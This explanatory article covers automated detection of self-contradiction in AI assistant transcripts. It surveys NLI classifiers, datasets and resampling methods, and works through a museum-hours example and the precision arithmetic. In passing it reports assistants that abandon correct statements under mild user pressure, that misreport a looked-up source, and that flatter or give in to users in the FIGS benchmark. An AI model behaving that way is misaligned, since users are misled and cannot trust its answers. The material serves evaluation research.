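# Automated detection of self-contradiction in long assistant transcripts

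## What counts as a self-contradiction in an assistant's transcript?

An AI assistant contradicts itself when statements it makes in the same conversation conflict, as when it names a museum's closing day and later plans a visit for that day. Automated detection uses software to find such conflicts in the transcript. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, used such a detector to score chatbots for consistency and to improve their replies. The problem seems to get worse in longer conversations. Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025), in *Audio MultiChallenge*, tested how well voice assistants stay consistent with their own earlier statements, and the pass rate fell from 33.3% on shorter tasks to 20.0% on tasks with three to five minutes of user speech.

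A transcript is the full record of a conversation between a user and an assistant. A turn is a single message, written by the assistant unless the text says otherwise. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false and that a reader can understand without the rest of the conversation.

That last condition takes work to apply, because most sentences in a conversation depend on the surrounding ones for their meaning. *CDCONV* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a collection of Chinese conversations for testing detectors, includes a chatbot that answers "Dogs, cats" and one question later says that it dislikes cats. The reader can see the conflict only by knowing that the first question was which animals it likes. In another example, the chatbot says that it loves rice and then, when the user asks about noodles, answers "I dislike!". Without the user's question, the chatbot would seem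 to have reversed itself.

### How strict should the definition be?

In the strict logical sense, two claims contradict each other if there is no possible world in which both are true. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, thought this definition too narrow to be useful, and counted two sentences as contradictory when they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". Their example is a pair of reports, one that Sally sold a boat to John and one that John sold a boat to Sally. Both could be true if there were two sales, but most readers would conclude that somebody had mixed up the names.

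Definitions that rely on likelihood differ in how much they count as a contradiction. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) includes any two utterances that the same persona would be unlikely to produce, such as "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor". *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of test conversations, goes further. In one of its deliberate flaws, an assistant calls something the primary factor and later calls it one of several factors. The emphasis has changed, but both statements can easily be true because a primary factor is one of several factors.

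A self-contradiction can be workably defined as two or more claims, asserted by the same assistant, that cannot reasonably all be true, where the assistant has announced no correction. With the word "reasonably", the definition covers pairs such as "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to ...", which could both be true but probably aren't, and excludes a mere shift of emphasis. It also requires the assistant to assert the claims itself. de Marneffe and colleagues also marked pairs in which two sources disagree, such as eyewitnesses who said that a man jumped a station turnstile and leaked documents suggesting that he walked in casually. An assistant that relays both accounts has not contradicted itself, because it has vouched for neither.

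The wording of a contradiction affects how hard it is to find. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictory pairs from news, Wikipedia and similar sources. Mismatched numbers accounted for 29.0% of the pairs, negation for 17.6% and antonyms for 9.2%, and software can often detect these without analyzing the meaning of the whole sentence. The remainder, a little under half, depended on subtler wording, sentence structure or knowledge of the world.

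### The three labels, and the sinking boat

Much of the vocabulary of detection comes from natural-language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained these labels to crowd workers without using formal logic. They showed each worker the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). For a caption saying that two dogs are running through a field, the three could be that there are animals outdoors, that puppies are chasing a stick, and that pets are sitting on a couch.

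The couch caption is false only if it describes the same dogs at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues illustrated this problem with two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the right label is neutral if there were two boats.

Annotators can't use a blanket rule that two sentences always describe the same event, or that they never do. An annotator who never assumes a shared event will find contradictions only between universal statements. One who always assumes it must say that "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts a remark about having a sandwich for lunch, because a single event cannot be both. Bowman and colleagues avoided this problem by tying both sentences to one photo. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus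 for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) extended the task to more abstract writing, which can't be tied to a photo, and reported the somewhat surprising result that annotators still agreed well on the labels. People seem to use common sense to decide whether two sentences describe the same event.

Contradiction-detection software needs an explicit rule for when two statements are about the same thing. De Marneffe and colleagues assumed that matching noun phrases referred to the same thing unless there was clear evidence otherwise, then filtered out pairs that described different events. Without such a filter, software would flag a contradiction between a statement that a moon of Pluto is about 25 miles across and one that Titan's diameter is 5,100 kilometres. On one set of test pairs, the filter raised the share of correct flags from 55% to 62%, while the share of real contradictions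 found fell only from 33% to 32%.

Contradictions are in one way easier to identify in a transcript than in isolated sentences, because the conversation usually shows what the assistant is talking about. *VISTA* (2025), a method for checking conversations claim by claim, gives the example of an assistant that says its brother lives out of town and later says he lives in the city. The two claims could be about different brothers if read separately, but in the conversation they are plainly about the same one.

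Whether a statement is true can also depend on when it is made. "The museum is open today" can be true on Sunday and false on Monday. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes time among the conditions in its instructions for a language model that inspects single answers to questions about images. To report what the paper calls a hard contradiction, the model must find two specific passages that cannot both be true and that concern the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions, time and convention of measurement. The answer must also still present both passages as valid.

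### A museum that closes on Mondays

Suppose a user is planning a few days in a city and asks about its museum. Over five turns the assistant makes these claims:

| Turn | What the assistant asserts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The city museum is closed on Mondays. |
| 2 | Monday morning is a good time to visit the city museum. |
| 3 | The city museum receives visitors only from Tuesday to Sunday. |
| 4 | Some museums in the city may open on Mondays. |
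| 5 | The assistant was wrong about the closing day: the city museum does open on Mondays. |

Five claims make ten pairs, two of which are self-contradictions. Turn 2 conflicts with turn 1, although the reader has to supply the fact that nobody can visit a closed museum. Turn 3 conflicts with turn 2 for the same reason. In turn 3, the assistant returns to its first position without mentioning the visit it suggested in turn 2.

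Turns 1 and 3 are the same claim in different words. Turn 4 is compatible with all the others because it concerns other museums and contains a hedge ("may"), a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim. Turn 5 agrees with turn 2 and directly contradicts turns 1 and 3, but it is an acknowledged correction, a later statement that openly replaces an earlier one. Hedges and corrections like these regularly cause false alarms.

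A correction exempts the statement that makes it but not earlier, unannounced conflicts, so the conflict between turns 1 and 2 still counts despite the correction in turn 5. Wang and colleagues would excuse that conflict, since they look only at what a finished answer still maintains. That seems too generous for a conversation, because the user read turn 2, and perhaps bought a train ticket, long before turn 5.

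If two claims contradict each other, at least one is false in the strict sense of contradiction, or very probably false in the looser sense. The contradiction alone doesn't show which. Someone who stopped reading at turn 3 might believe the closure because the assistant had stated it twice, and would be wrong if turn 5 is right. Consistent claims can also be false, since an assistant that gives the wrong closing day in every turn never contradicts itself. Wang and colleagues accordingly tell their judge to pass an answer that is wrong but consistent with itself.

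### Conflicts of other kinds

Corrections are harder to distinguish from self-contradictions than the museum example suggests, because assistants often give way under mild pressure. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that tells a user to register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi. Later the user remarks that, with the Wi-Fi connected, all that remains is to choose a book. Most of the leading models of the time agreed, which is a self-contradiction. If the assistant had said it was mistaken about registration, that would have been an acknowledged correction, though a bad one. Gosai and colleagues would still mark it down, because they look for assistants that abandon earlier statements without justification. Their standard catches more of what annoys users, but it requires a judgement about whether the new evidence was good enough.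 Checking only for an announced correction is simpler, because the announcement is in the text, but it doesn't count an assistant that gives way and apologises.

Changes that the user asked for do not count either. If the user moves the museum visit to Tuesday, the new plan conflicts with the old one, but the assistant has made no error. Shil and Samui (2026) give the example of a coffee brand whose owner replaces an energetic slogan with a relaxing one. Their system, *SKG-Eval*, stores an assistant's claims as a graph. It keeps the old slogan in memory but leaves it out of the comparison.

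Inconsistencies in hypotheticals and role-play don't count as self-contradictions because the assistant is not asserting anything in its own voice. "If the museum opened on Mondays, you could go then" is not a claim about opening hours. Shil and Samui label each extracted claim as statement, advice or hypothetical and mostly compare only claims with the same label. This makes sense for hypotheticals, but it would probably miss the conflict between a statement and a recommendation in turns 1 and 2 of the museum transcript. Gosai and colleagues do test established personas, so a role-played detective who forgets his own alibi could fail their benchmark, but that is a continuity error in the story.

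An assistant's statements can also conflict with something outside them. Zheng and colleagues call a contradiction intrinsic when it lies inside the conversation and extrinsic when the conversation clashes with a profile, a knowledge base or facts about the world. A conflict with a tool result or an uploaded document also counts as extrinsic. Suppose an assistant looks up a museum's website, finds that the museum opens daily and tells the user that it is closed on Mondays. The assistant has misreported its source, but it contradicts itself only if it also tells the user in another turn that the museum opens daily.

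Failing to keep following a user's instruction is also different from self-contradiction. In one of Sirdeshmukh and colleagues' examples, the user asks never to hear about films with an age rating of 15 or 18. An assistant that later recommends one has disobeyed the user but has not contradicted itself, because the instruction was the user's and is neither true nor false. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues test for this failure separately, as "instruction retention".

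### Units and measures

The smallest unit to score is a pair of claims. Welleck and colleagues assumed that every contradiction lies within one pair of sentences, which makes it easy to use an NLI model for detection. This assumption leaves out joint inconsistency, where three or more claims conflict even though every pair is compatible. For example, a museum cannot be open six days a week, closed on Mondays and closed on Thursdays, though any two of these claims could be true together.

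Nie and colleagues scored individual turns, asking whether the last message contradicts anything earlier in the conversation and, if so, which messages are the evidence. The largest unit is the whole conversation. Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) worked at that scale in *CONTRADOC*, though with news articles, stories and encyclopaedia entries. They asked language models whether a document contradicted itself anywhere. They noted that a model can answer yes without having found the contradiction, so in a further test they also asked for the contradictory sentence.

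A contradiction rate means little unless its author names the unit, because the unit changes the result. The museum transcript has contradictions in two of its ten pairs (20%), two of its five turns (40%) and its one conversation (100%).

Researchers compare a detector's flags with human labels, whatever the unit. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 pairs of claims.

| | Contradictory | Not contradictory | Total |
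|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of items that are contradictory, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Recall is the share of contradictions that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-contradictory items that it doesn't flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here about 0.43. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

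A detector's precision depends heavily on the base rate of contradictions. Given 500 contradictory pairs and 500 others, a detector with 80% recall and 90% specificity raises 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, for a precision of 89%. Test sets are often balanced like this. Half of the 764 conversations between people and chatbots in Nie and colleagues' test set end in a contradiction, and Li and colleagues used 449 self-contradictory documents and 442 others. Contradictions are much rarer in ordinary conversation. Zheng and colleagues read 200 conversations with two Chinese chatbots and found roughly one contradiction in each, over about 30 turns. At one contradictory reply in 30, the same detector's precision would be only about 22%. Those chatbots are old now, and the rate for a current assistant may be quite different.

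## How does an entailment classifier compare one turn with another?

An entailment classifier is a model trained on NLI data. It takes two texts and gives a probability for each of the three labels, for example 0.04 for entailment, 0.10 for neutral and 0.86 for contradiction. To use it on a conversation, one has to choose which two texts to compare. Welleck and colleagues compared two sentences from the same speaker at a time, because they looked for contradictions only within pairs of sentences.

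Training the classifier also required examples that sounded like conversation. The researchers took sentences from Persona-Chat, a collection of chats between crowd workers who each played a character described by a short list of personal facts. Annotators reduced each fact to a triple, so that "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog), and software attached the triples to utterances that seemed to express the same facts. Two sentences with the same triple counted as entailment. Contradictions came from changing one part of the triple, such as from liking an activity to disliking it, from short to tall, or from three sisters to four. This gave 310,110 training pairs without anyone labeling each pair by hand.

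A classifier trained on these conversation pairs labelled 89.96% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 47.03% for the same kind of classifier trained on Bowman and colleagues' photo captions. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.96%. Welleck and colleagues then used a somewhat better classifier to re-rank a chatbot's candidate replies. On one test set, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the chatbot's persona fell from 32.5% to 9.0%.

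Most of these pairs, though, consist of an utterance and a persona fact from the speaker's list, or of two persona facts. These facts are short and plainly worded, unlike many conversation turns.

### One long history or many pairs

Nie and colleagues built DECODE, a dataset of contradictions between turns. They gave crowd workers part of a conversation between two people and asked them to continue it so that the last message contradicted something said earlier. The workers produced 17,713 contradictory conversations and marked the conflicting messages in each. Three more annotators all confirmed the contradiction in 4,121 of these, which Nie and colleagues kept for validation and testing. They also added an equal number of conversations without a contradiction.

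Their main classifier was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, which they trained to output one of two labels, contradiction or non-contradiction. They tried two ways of giving it a conversation.

In the unstructured method, software joins all the earlier messages by both speakers into one long text, with markers to show who is speaking. The classifier compares this text with the last message and gives a single probability.

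In the utterance-based method, the classifier compares the last message with each earlier message by the same speaker, one at a time. The highest probability becomes the score:

score(turn n) = max { f(turn i, turn n) : i < n, same speaker }

Here f is the probability that the two turns contradict each other. The detector flags turn n if the score is above a threshold, normally 0.5. It can also list every earlier turn whose own score passes a threshold, so a reviewer knows where to look.

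The table below applies the formula to the museum transcript. The scores are invented.

| | Against turn 1 | Against turn 2 | Against turn 3 | Against turn 4 | Highest | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | 0.71 | | | | 0.71 | Yes |
| Turn 3 | 0.03 | 0.64 | | | 0.64 | Yes |
| Turn 4 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.41 | | 0.41 | No |
| Turn 5 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.97 | Yes |

The flags on turns 2 and 3 are correct, but the flag on turn 5 is a false alarm because that turn is an acknowledged correction. Turn 5 would plausibly get the highest score, since it negates turn 1 almost word for word, while the conflict between turns 1 and 2 has to be inferred. The formula doesn't exempt corrections, so the classifier must learn to exempt them in training, or a separate filter must remove them.

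Another drawback of taking the maximum is that false alarms become more likely as the transcript gets longer. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs and its errors are independent. A turn with 50 earlier turns then has a 39% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a late turn will still get more false alarms than an early one.

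### Which method works better?

Nie and colleagues tested both methods on human-human and human-chatbot conversations. Both tests are balanced, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. "All" means five collections of NLI data, including DECODE and Dialogue NLI.

| Method | Training data | Accuracy, people only | Accuracy, people and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | All | 97.46% | 77.09% |
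| Unstructured | DECODE | 96.85% | 70.03% |
| Utterance-based | All | 94.19% | 83.64% |
| Utterance-based | DECODE | 93.19% | 84.69% |
| Utterance-based | Dialogue NLI | 76.54% | 75.26% |

The unstructured method did better on conversations like those in DECODE's training set but clearly worse on chatbot conversations, which are the ones that matter for checking an assistant.

To find out why the unstructured method did so well on the first test, Nie and colleagues took contradictory conversations and deleted the turns that the last message contradicted. In one conversation, a speaker calls sprouts and liver disgusting and later says they sound delicious. Once the first remark is deleted, a detector should not flag the conversation. The unstructured model trained on DECODE still flagged about two thirds of the altered conversations, getting only 34.4% right. The utterance-based model got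 78.4% right.

The unstructured model had evidently learned to recognise surface cues, which are text features that tend to accompany a contradiction without being one. People asked to write a contradiction may well write a recognisable kind of sentence, and a classifier can score highly by detecting it. The utterance-based model relied less on such cues but still flagged more than a fifth of the altered conversations.

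Other datasets have the same weakness. When Welleck and colleagues gave a classifier only one sentence of each pair, it still labelled 51.52% correctly, well above the 34.96% from always giving the most common label. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related test with DeBERTa, a successor to RoBERTa, used to detect invented content in replies by comparing them with a source text. Removing the source lowered the F1 on dialogue only from 0.82 to 0.79. Although that task did not compare replies with earlier turns, the result is a good reason to repeat the deletion test on any new contradiction detector.

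A detector can also reach the right verdict from the wrong messages. When Nie and colleagues required the utterance-based model to identify exactly the right earlier messages as well, its score on the conversations between people fell from 93.19% to 80.86%.

### Three false alarms for every right flag

Nie and colleagues also ran their detectors on every chatbot message in the original logs, where contradictions are much rarer than in the balanced tests. Of 8,933 messages, 381 were contradictory, a base rate of 4.3%. Even that may be high for ordinary use, because workers in some of the conversations had instructions to goad the chatbot into contradicting itself.

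The best detector, again the utterance-based RoBERTa trained on DECODE, had a recall of 74.28% and a precision of 23.94%, with 283 correct flags and about 900 false alarms. Its overall accuracy was about 89%, lower than the 95.73% that a detector would achieve by never flagging anything. The unstructured version had a lower recall, 50.13%, and a lower precision, 17.05%.

The scores worked better for ranking messages than for deciding which to flag. The best detector scores a randomly chosen contradictory message higher than a randomly chosen non-contradictory one about 87% of the time. A chatbot could use such a detector to screen its replies before sending them, because a false alarm would only mean writing the reply again. Someone auditing finished transcripts would have to read about four flagged messages to find one real contradiction.

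### Contradictions written by machines

DECODE's training examples come from people who were trying to contradict themselves, and they look different from the contradictions chatbots produce by accident. For *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024), Sato, Akama and colleagues gathered replies from eight models, including ChatGPT, to follow-up questions about something the speaker had already said. In one conversation, a speaker mentions hurting a toe doing ballet. Asked whether they practise often, one model replies as that speaker and says it doesn't do ballet.

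Sato and colleagues trained a RoBERTa detector on part of DECODE and tested it on balanced sets, where guessing would score about 50%. It scored 95.2% on human-written contradictions, but on the replies of the eight models it did not do much better than guessing, scoring between 54.0% and 65.5%, with 65.0% for ChatGPT. The detector didn't have to search the history, because each test item already contained the relevant earlier message.

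That is much lower than the 84.69% that Nie and colleagues reported for chatbots. Part of the gap comes from the detector, since Sato and colleagues' version scored only 74.9% on Nie and colleagues' chatbot conversations. The rest presumably comes from the test material. A reply to a follow-up question stays on the topic of the earlier message whether or not it contradicts that message, so a detector can't use a shared topic to tell the two cases apart.

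To improve accuracy, Sato and colleagues trained detectors on machine-written contradictions. They used the same amount of data from seven of the models and tested each detector on contradictions from the model they had left out. Accuracy rose to between 69.0% and 80.0%, with 79.0% for ChatGPT. These detectors scored only about 84% on human-written contradictions, so the two kinds of text call for somewhat different training.

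Some machine-written replies contradict themselves within a single turn, which people rarely do. For example, one model's reply described a place as somewhere the speaker had been before, and in the next sentence as part of a country the speaker had never visited. For seven of the eight models, at least 4 of 50 sampled contradictory replies had this kind of conflict. Sato and colleagues found none in 200 human-written examples. The utterance-based formula never compares a turn with itself, so a detector that uses it can catch such a reply only if one of the conflicting statements also contradicts an earlier turn.

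Other replies were ambiguous. In one, a speaker reports a promising interview and then says it must have gone well "because they called me back to set up an interview". If this is a second interview, there is no contradiction.

### When the user's question carries the meaning

Zheng and colleagues' CDCONV also uses chatbots' own replies, in this case in Chinese. It contains 11,660 short conversations, each with two user messages and two chatbot replies. The chatbots were EVA and PLATO, leading Chinese systems of the time. Automatically written user messages provoked them in several ways, for example by rephrasing a question or asking about something already said.

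Human annotators sorted the contradictions into three types. About 70% were history contradictions, which conflict with an earlier message, as when a chatbot says it is in Beijing and then says it is in Shanghai. In an intra-sentence contradiction, the reply conflicts with itself, as when a chatbot is asked whether it has children and answers "No, I only have a daughter." The third type, role confusion, covers replies that would make more sense coming from the user.

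Zheng and colleagues compared three inputs for the classifier. With only the chatbot's two replies, RoBERTa detected contradictions with 75.7% accuracy. Adding the user's messages raised this to 78.6%. A chain of three classifiers, each detecting one type of contradiction from the messages relevant to it, reached 80.4%. The chain's F1 was 71.0% for history contradictions but only 48.1% for role confusion and 33.0% for intra-sentence contradictions.

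This only appears to conflict with Nie and colleagues' finding that separate pairs work better than the whole history, because both groups found that more context helps when the test conversations resemble the training ones. Nie and colleagues also tested their detectors on a different kind of conversation, where the advantage disappeared. The gain in CDCONV might disappear in such a test too. Its conversations are also so short that including the user's messages adds little irrelevant text.

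Still, some replies can't be understood without the user's messages, as with the chatbot that answered only "Dogs, cats". Nie and colleagues acknowledged a similar limitation in the utterance-based method, since a pronoun in one speaker's message may refer to something the other speaker brought up. Attaching each question to its answer before the comparison would help with short answers, but not with references to something several turns back.

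### Longer answers and newer models

Researchers still apply entailment classifiers to the output of recent models. *Eval4Sim* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) used one to examine conversations in which Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models played human characters. The classifier, a DeBERTa model trained on Dialogue NLI, compares pairs of utterances by the same speaker within a window of five turns. The self-contradiction rate is the share of these pairs that it labels as contradictory with a confidence of at least 0.7. The window reduces the number of comparisons, and so the number of false alarms, but the classifier cannot find contradictions between the start and end of a conversation, which typically runs to about 30 messages.

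In *D-SMART*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) used an entailment classifier to compare each turn of a conversation with the history before it. They calculated a consistency score, (E − C + 1) ÷ 2, from the classifier's probabilities of entailment (E) and contradiction (C). The score runs from 0 for certain contradiction to 1 for certain entailment. GPT-4o averaged 0.594 without the memory system they designed and 0.692 with it.

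These averages are hard to interpret as evidence of contradiction. A turn that only adds new information is neutral towards the history and scores about 0.5, although most good answers do this. An assistant could raise its score by repeating itself. The average also doesn't distinguish a conversation full of neutral turns from one in which entailments and contradictions cancel out. Looking at C separately would be a better way to find contradictions.

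Neither measure shows how many real contradictions the classifier finds in a current assistant's transcript. Sato and colleagues' test on ChatGPT comes closer, but that version of ChatGPT is several generations old and was responding to casual chat.

Messages in Persona-Chat average about 12 words by Bao and colleagues' count, whereas an assistant's answer can run to several hundred words and make dozens of claims. If one claim conflicts with an earlier turn and the rest agree with it, a single label for the pair of turns may easily miss the conflict.

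Many classifiers also have a fixed input limit. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented content, uses a RoBERTa classifier that accepts 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and cuts off the rest. Two long answers can together exceed that limit, and the unstructured method would exceed it after a few turns. The benchmark's software splits the answer being checked into sentences, scores each one and keeps the highest contradiction score. Splitting the answers in a transcript this way would avoid most of the truncation, but comparing two answers of 20 sentences each would mean scoring 400 sentence pairs, and a sentence on its own may not show what "it" or "that option" refers to.

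Shil and Samui name three weaknesses of entailment classifiers in long conversations: lost text, opposites in different wording (such as "increases" and "reduces"), and changed numbers in otherwise identical claims (such as water boiling at 100°C and then at 90°C). They argue that in the last case the many shared words outweigh the one number that differs. This is plausible, but they didn't test an entailment classifier. Welleck and colleagues' training data had thousands of pairs that differ only in a number, so it is at least possible to train a classifier on this pattern.

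Contradictions that require arithmetic are harder to detect. In one CDCONV conversation, a chatbot says that it works two or three hours a day, then gives its hours as 8.30 in the morning to 6.30 in the evening. The classifiers missed this contradiction. The two replies have no number in common, and they conflict only once the reader calculates that the second describes a ten-hour day.

A classifier's confidence can be misleading too. *BiCon-Gate* (2026), a method for checking facts in dialogue, corrects the probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the classifier less confident, and the one that best fitted a set of labelled dialogues was 4.96. If the raw scores are 6 for contradiction, 1 for neutral and 0 for entailment, this correction lowers the probability of contradiction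 from 99% to 60%, and the pair no longer passes a threshold of 0.7 like the one in *Eval4Sim*. The right constant depends on the classifier and the material, so setting a threshold for an assistant's transcripts requires some labelled transcripts of the same kind.

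## What does asking the model again reveal?

An entailment classifier compares statements already in the transcript, while a resampling check has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers. These can differ because language models generate text partly at random. The check relies on the idea that answers vary more when the model lacks the information to answer.

Asking the model again reveals conflicts between the answer the assistant gave and others it might have given. Suppose the assistant says in turn 1 that the city museum is closed on Mondays. If ten new answers to the same question give Monday six times and Tuesday four times, the model's answer about the closing day is uncertain. The transcript still contains no contradiction, because the user saw only one answer.

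Answers can also be stable under resampling and still contradict each other. For example, a model might answer "Mondays" whenever it is asked about the closing day, and recommend Monday morning whenever it is asked for a quiet time to visit. So resampling can't replace a comparison between turns, though it can help explain a conflict that the comparison has found.

### A second sentence for the same place

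In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) used "self-contradiction" to mean conflicts between samples. They had a model write encyclopaedia-style descriptions, then tried to make it contradict each sentence.

In a description of the computer scientist William T. Freeman, ChatGPT wrote that he was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States. A small extraction program reduced this sentence to a subject, a relation and an object. The software then gave ChatGPT the text before the sentence, along with "He; was born;" and a blank, and prompted it to write the next sentence, filling in the blank. This time ChatGPT wrote that Freeman was born in 1960.

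A separate model call judges whether the two sentences conflict. Its prompt includes both sentences and the opening of the description, and it must explain its reasoning before answering yes or no. If the answer is yes, another call rewrites the original sentence without the conflicting information, which in this case left "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." The software goes through the whole text this way three times, then deletes any sentence that still has a conflict. According to Wikipedia, Freeman was born in 1957, so both of ChatGPT's dates were wrong.

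The number of contradictions depended heavily on how the software asked ChatGPT for the second sentence.

| Request for the second sentence | Sentences with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Rephrase the original sentence | 0.2% |
| Continue the text freely | 5.1% |
| Answer questions about the original sentence | 10.3% |
| Fill the blank | 17.7% |

A rephrased sentence is supposed to keep its meaning, and a free continuation often moves to another subject. Filling in a blank keeps the subject fixed but allows the fact to change. The 17.7% is therefore the share of sentences that ChatGPT could be led to contradict with this request, not the share that contradict another sentence in a finished text.

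The main test used 360 descriptions from four models, with human labels for the sentence pairs. The other three models had contradiction rates from 15.7% (GPT-4) to 22.9% (Vicuna-13B, a small open model). With ChatGPT as the judge, detection reached an F1 of about 80%, ranging from 78.6% on Vicuna's text to 83.7% on ChatGPT's own. The revisions removed 76.3% to 89.5% of the contradictions. These models are now several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

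Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that their design covers only two sentences sampled at the same position in a text. They left conflicts between different positions to future work. This limitation matters more here than the age of the models, because the conflicts in a transcript are between different positions.

### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) samples complete new answers instead of single sentences. It gives the model the same prompt 20 more times and compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer. The paper tests five comparison methods, including one that uses an entailment classifier.

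The classifier produces raw scores for contradiction (z_c) and entailment (z_e). For sentence i of the original answer and new answer n, the probability of contradiction is

P(i, n) = exp(z_c) ÷ [exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)]

and the sentence's score is the average over all N new answers:

S(i) = [P(i, 1) + P(i, 2) + … + P(i, N)] ÷ N

In turn 2 of the museum transcript, the assistant recommends Monday morning for a visit. If the model produces five new versions of that turn, with contradiction probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the score is their mean, 3.4 ÷ 5 = 0.68. Four of the five versions conflict with the recommendation, perhaps because they say the museum is closed on Monday.

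The formula leaves out the neutral label, which keeps the score between 0 and 1 but can inflate it. If a new answer doesn't mention the museum's hours, the classifier might give 0.02 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.08 for contradiction. The formula turns this into 0.08 ÷ 0.10, or 0.80, which looks like strong evidence of a conflict. Long answers in a transcript often cover different points, so it would be safer to skip samples that the classifier scores as mostly neutral.

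Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 GPT-3 passages, mostly about people, in which annotators had judged 73% of the sentences inaccurate. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. The classifier version scored 92.5 for finding inaccurate sentences, against 73.0 for a random ordering. Asking a language model whether each sample supported the sentence scored slightly higher, at 93.4, but took more computing. Cutting the number of samples from 20 to 4 in this second version lowered its correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76.

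These results show that unstable statements are often false, but they don't show how often an assistant contradicts its own earlier turns.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how much sampled answers vary in meaning. They sampled ten answers to a question and grouped two answers together if each entailed the other, given the question. "It closes on Mondays" and "Monday is the closing day" would go in one group and "Tuesday" in another.

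If p_k is the share of the model's answers that fall in group k, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p_k ln p_k

The original version calculates these shares from the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. A simpler version, which performs about as well, counts the answers in each group. With seven answers for Monday and three for Tuesday, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and about 2.30 if each had a different meaning.

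Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. AUROC here is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Entropy calculated from the exact wording, without grouping answers by meaning, reached 0.691.

Semantic entropy is a score for the whole question, while SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence. A question with an entropy of 0.61 has that score whether the transcript contains the majority answer or the minority one, so judging a claim in the transcript also requires checking which group of answers it falls in.

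An assistant's long answers would need to be split into separate claims before the model is asked about them again. If the model just rewrites a sentence of a biography, it may describe the person's family one time and profession the next, so the two versions can differ without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question.

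Later tests on other material have been less favourable. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT on its own benchmark. The paper describes a rival method, which scored 0.825 in its best run, so its comparison may understate how well the older methods can perform.

### Resampling a turn in a conversation

To check a turn, the software has to keep everything before it unchanged, including the user's messages. Otherwise the conversations soon diverge, and a changed answer may simply be a response to a different conversation. *FIGS* (2026), a test of whether assistants give in to users or flatter them, ran whole conversations three times. Only 2% of the pairs of runs matched exactly, and only 49% to 62% of the scenarios on flattery and giving in had the same verdict all three times. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented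 Commercial Recommendation* (2026) measured the overlap between the websites retrieved in different runs of buyer-led conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap fell from 0.387 at the first turn to 0.093 at the fourth.

Resampling each turn with the history fixed can show which of two conflicting claims is unstable. In the museum example, turn 2 scored 0.68. Suppose five new versions of turn 1 give contradiction probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, for a score of 0.08. In that case, the model nearly always says that the museum is closed on Mondays, and the recommendation for Monday was partly due to chance. If both turns had low scores, the contradiction would probably recur whenever a user asked these two questions. A stable claim can still be false, so the scores don't show when the museum is open.

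The software can also compare the new versions of turn 2 with turn 1 instead of with the original turn 2. The share that conflicts with turn 1, say one in five, is a rough estimate of how often the assistant contradicts itself at this point in this conversation. Here resampling does measure conflict with the transcript, because the user actually read turn 1.

How often a model's repeated answers agree depends on how finely the answers are categorized. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), language models played people someone was trying to persuade, and replied three times to the same message after the same history. Two replies from the same model received the same yes-or-no label in 90% to 97% of pairs, but the same label from a set of seven in only 57% to 75%.

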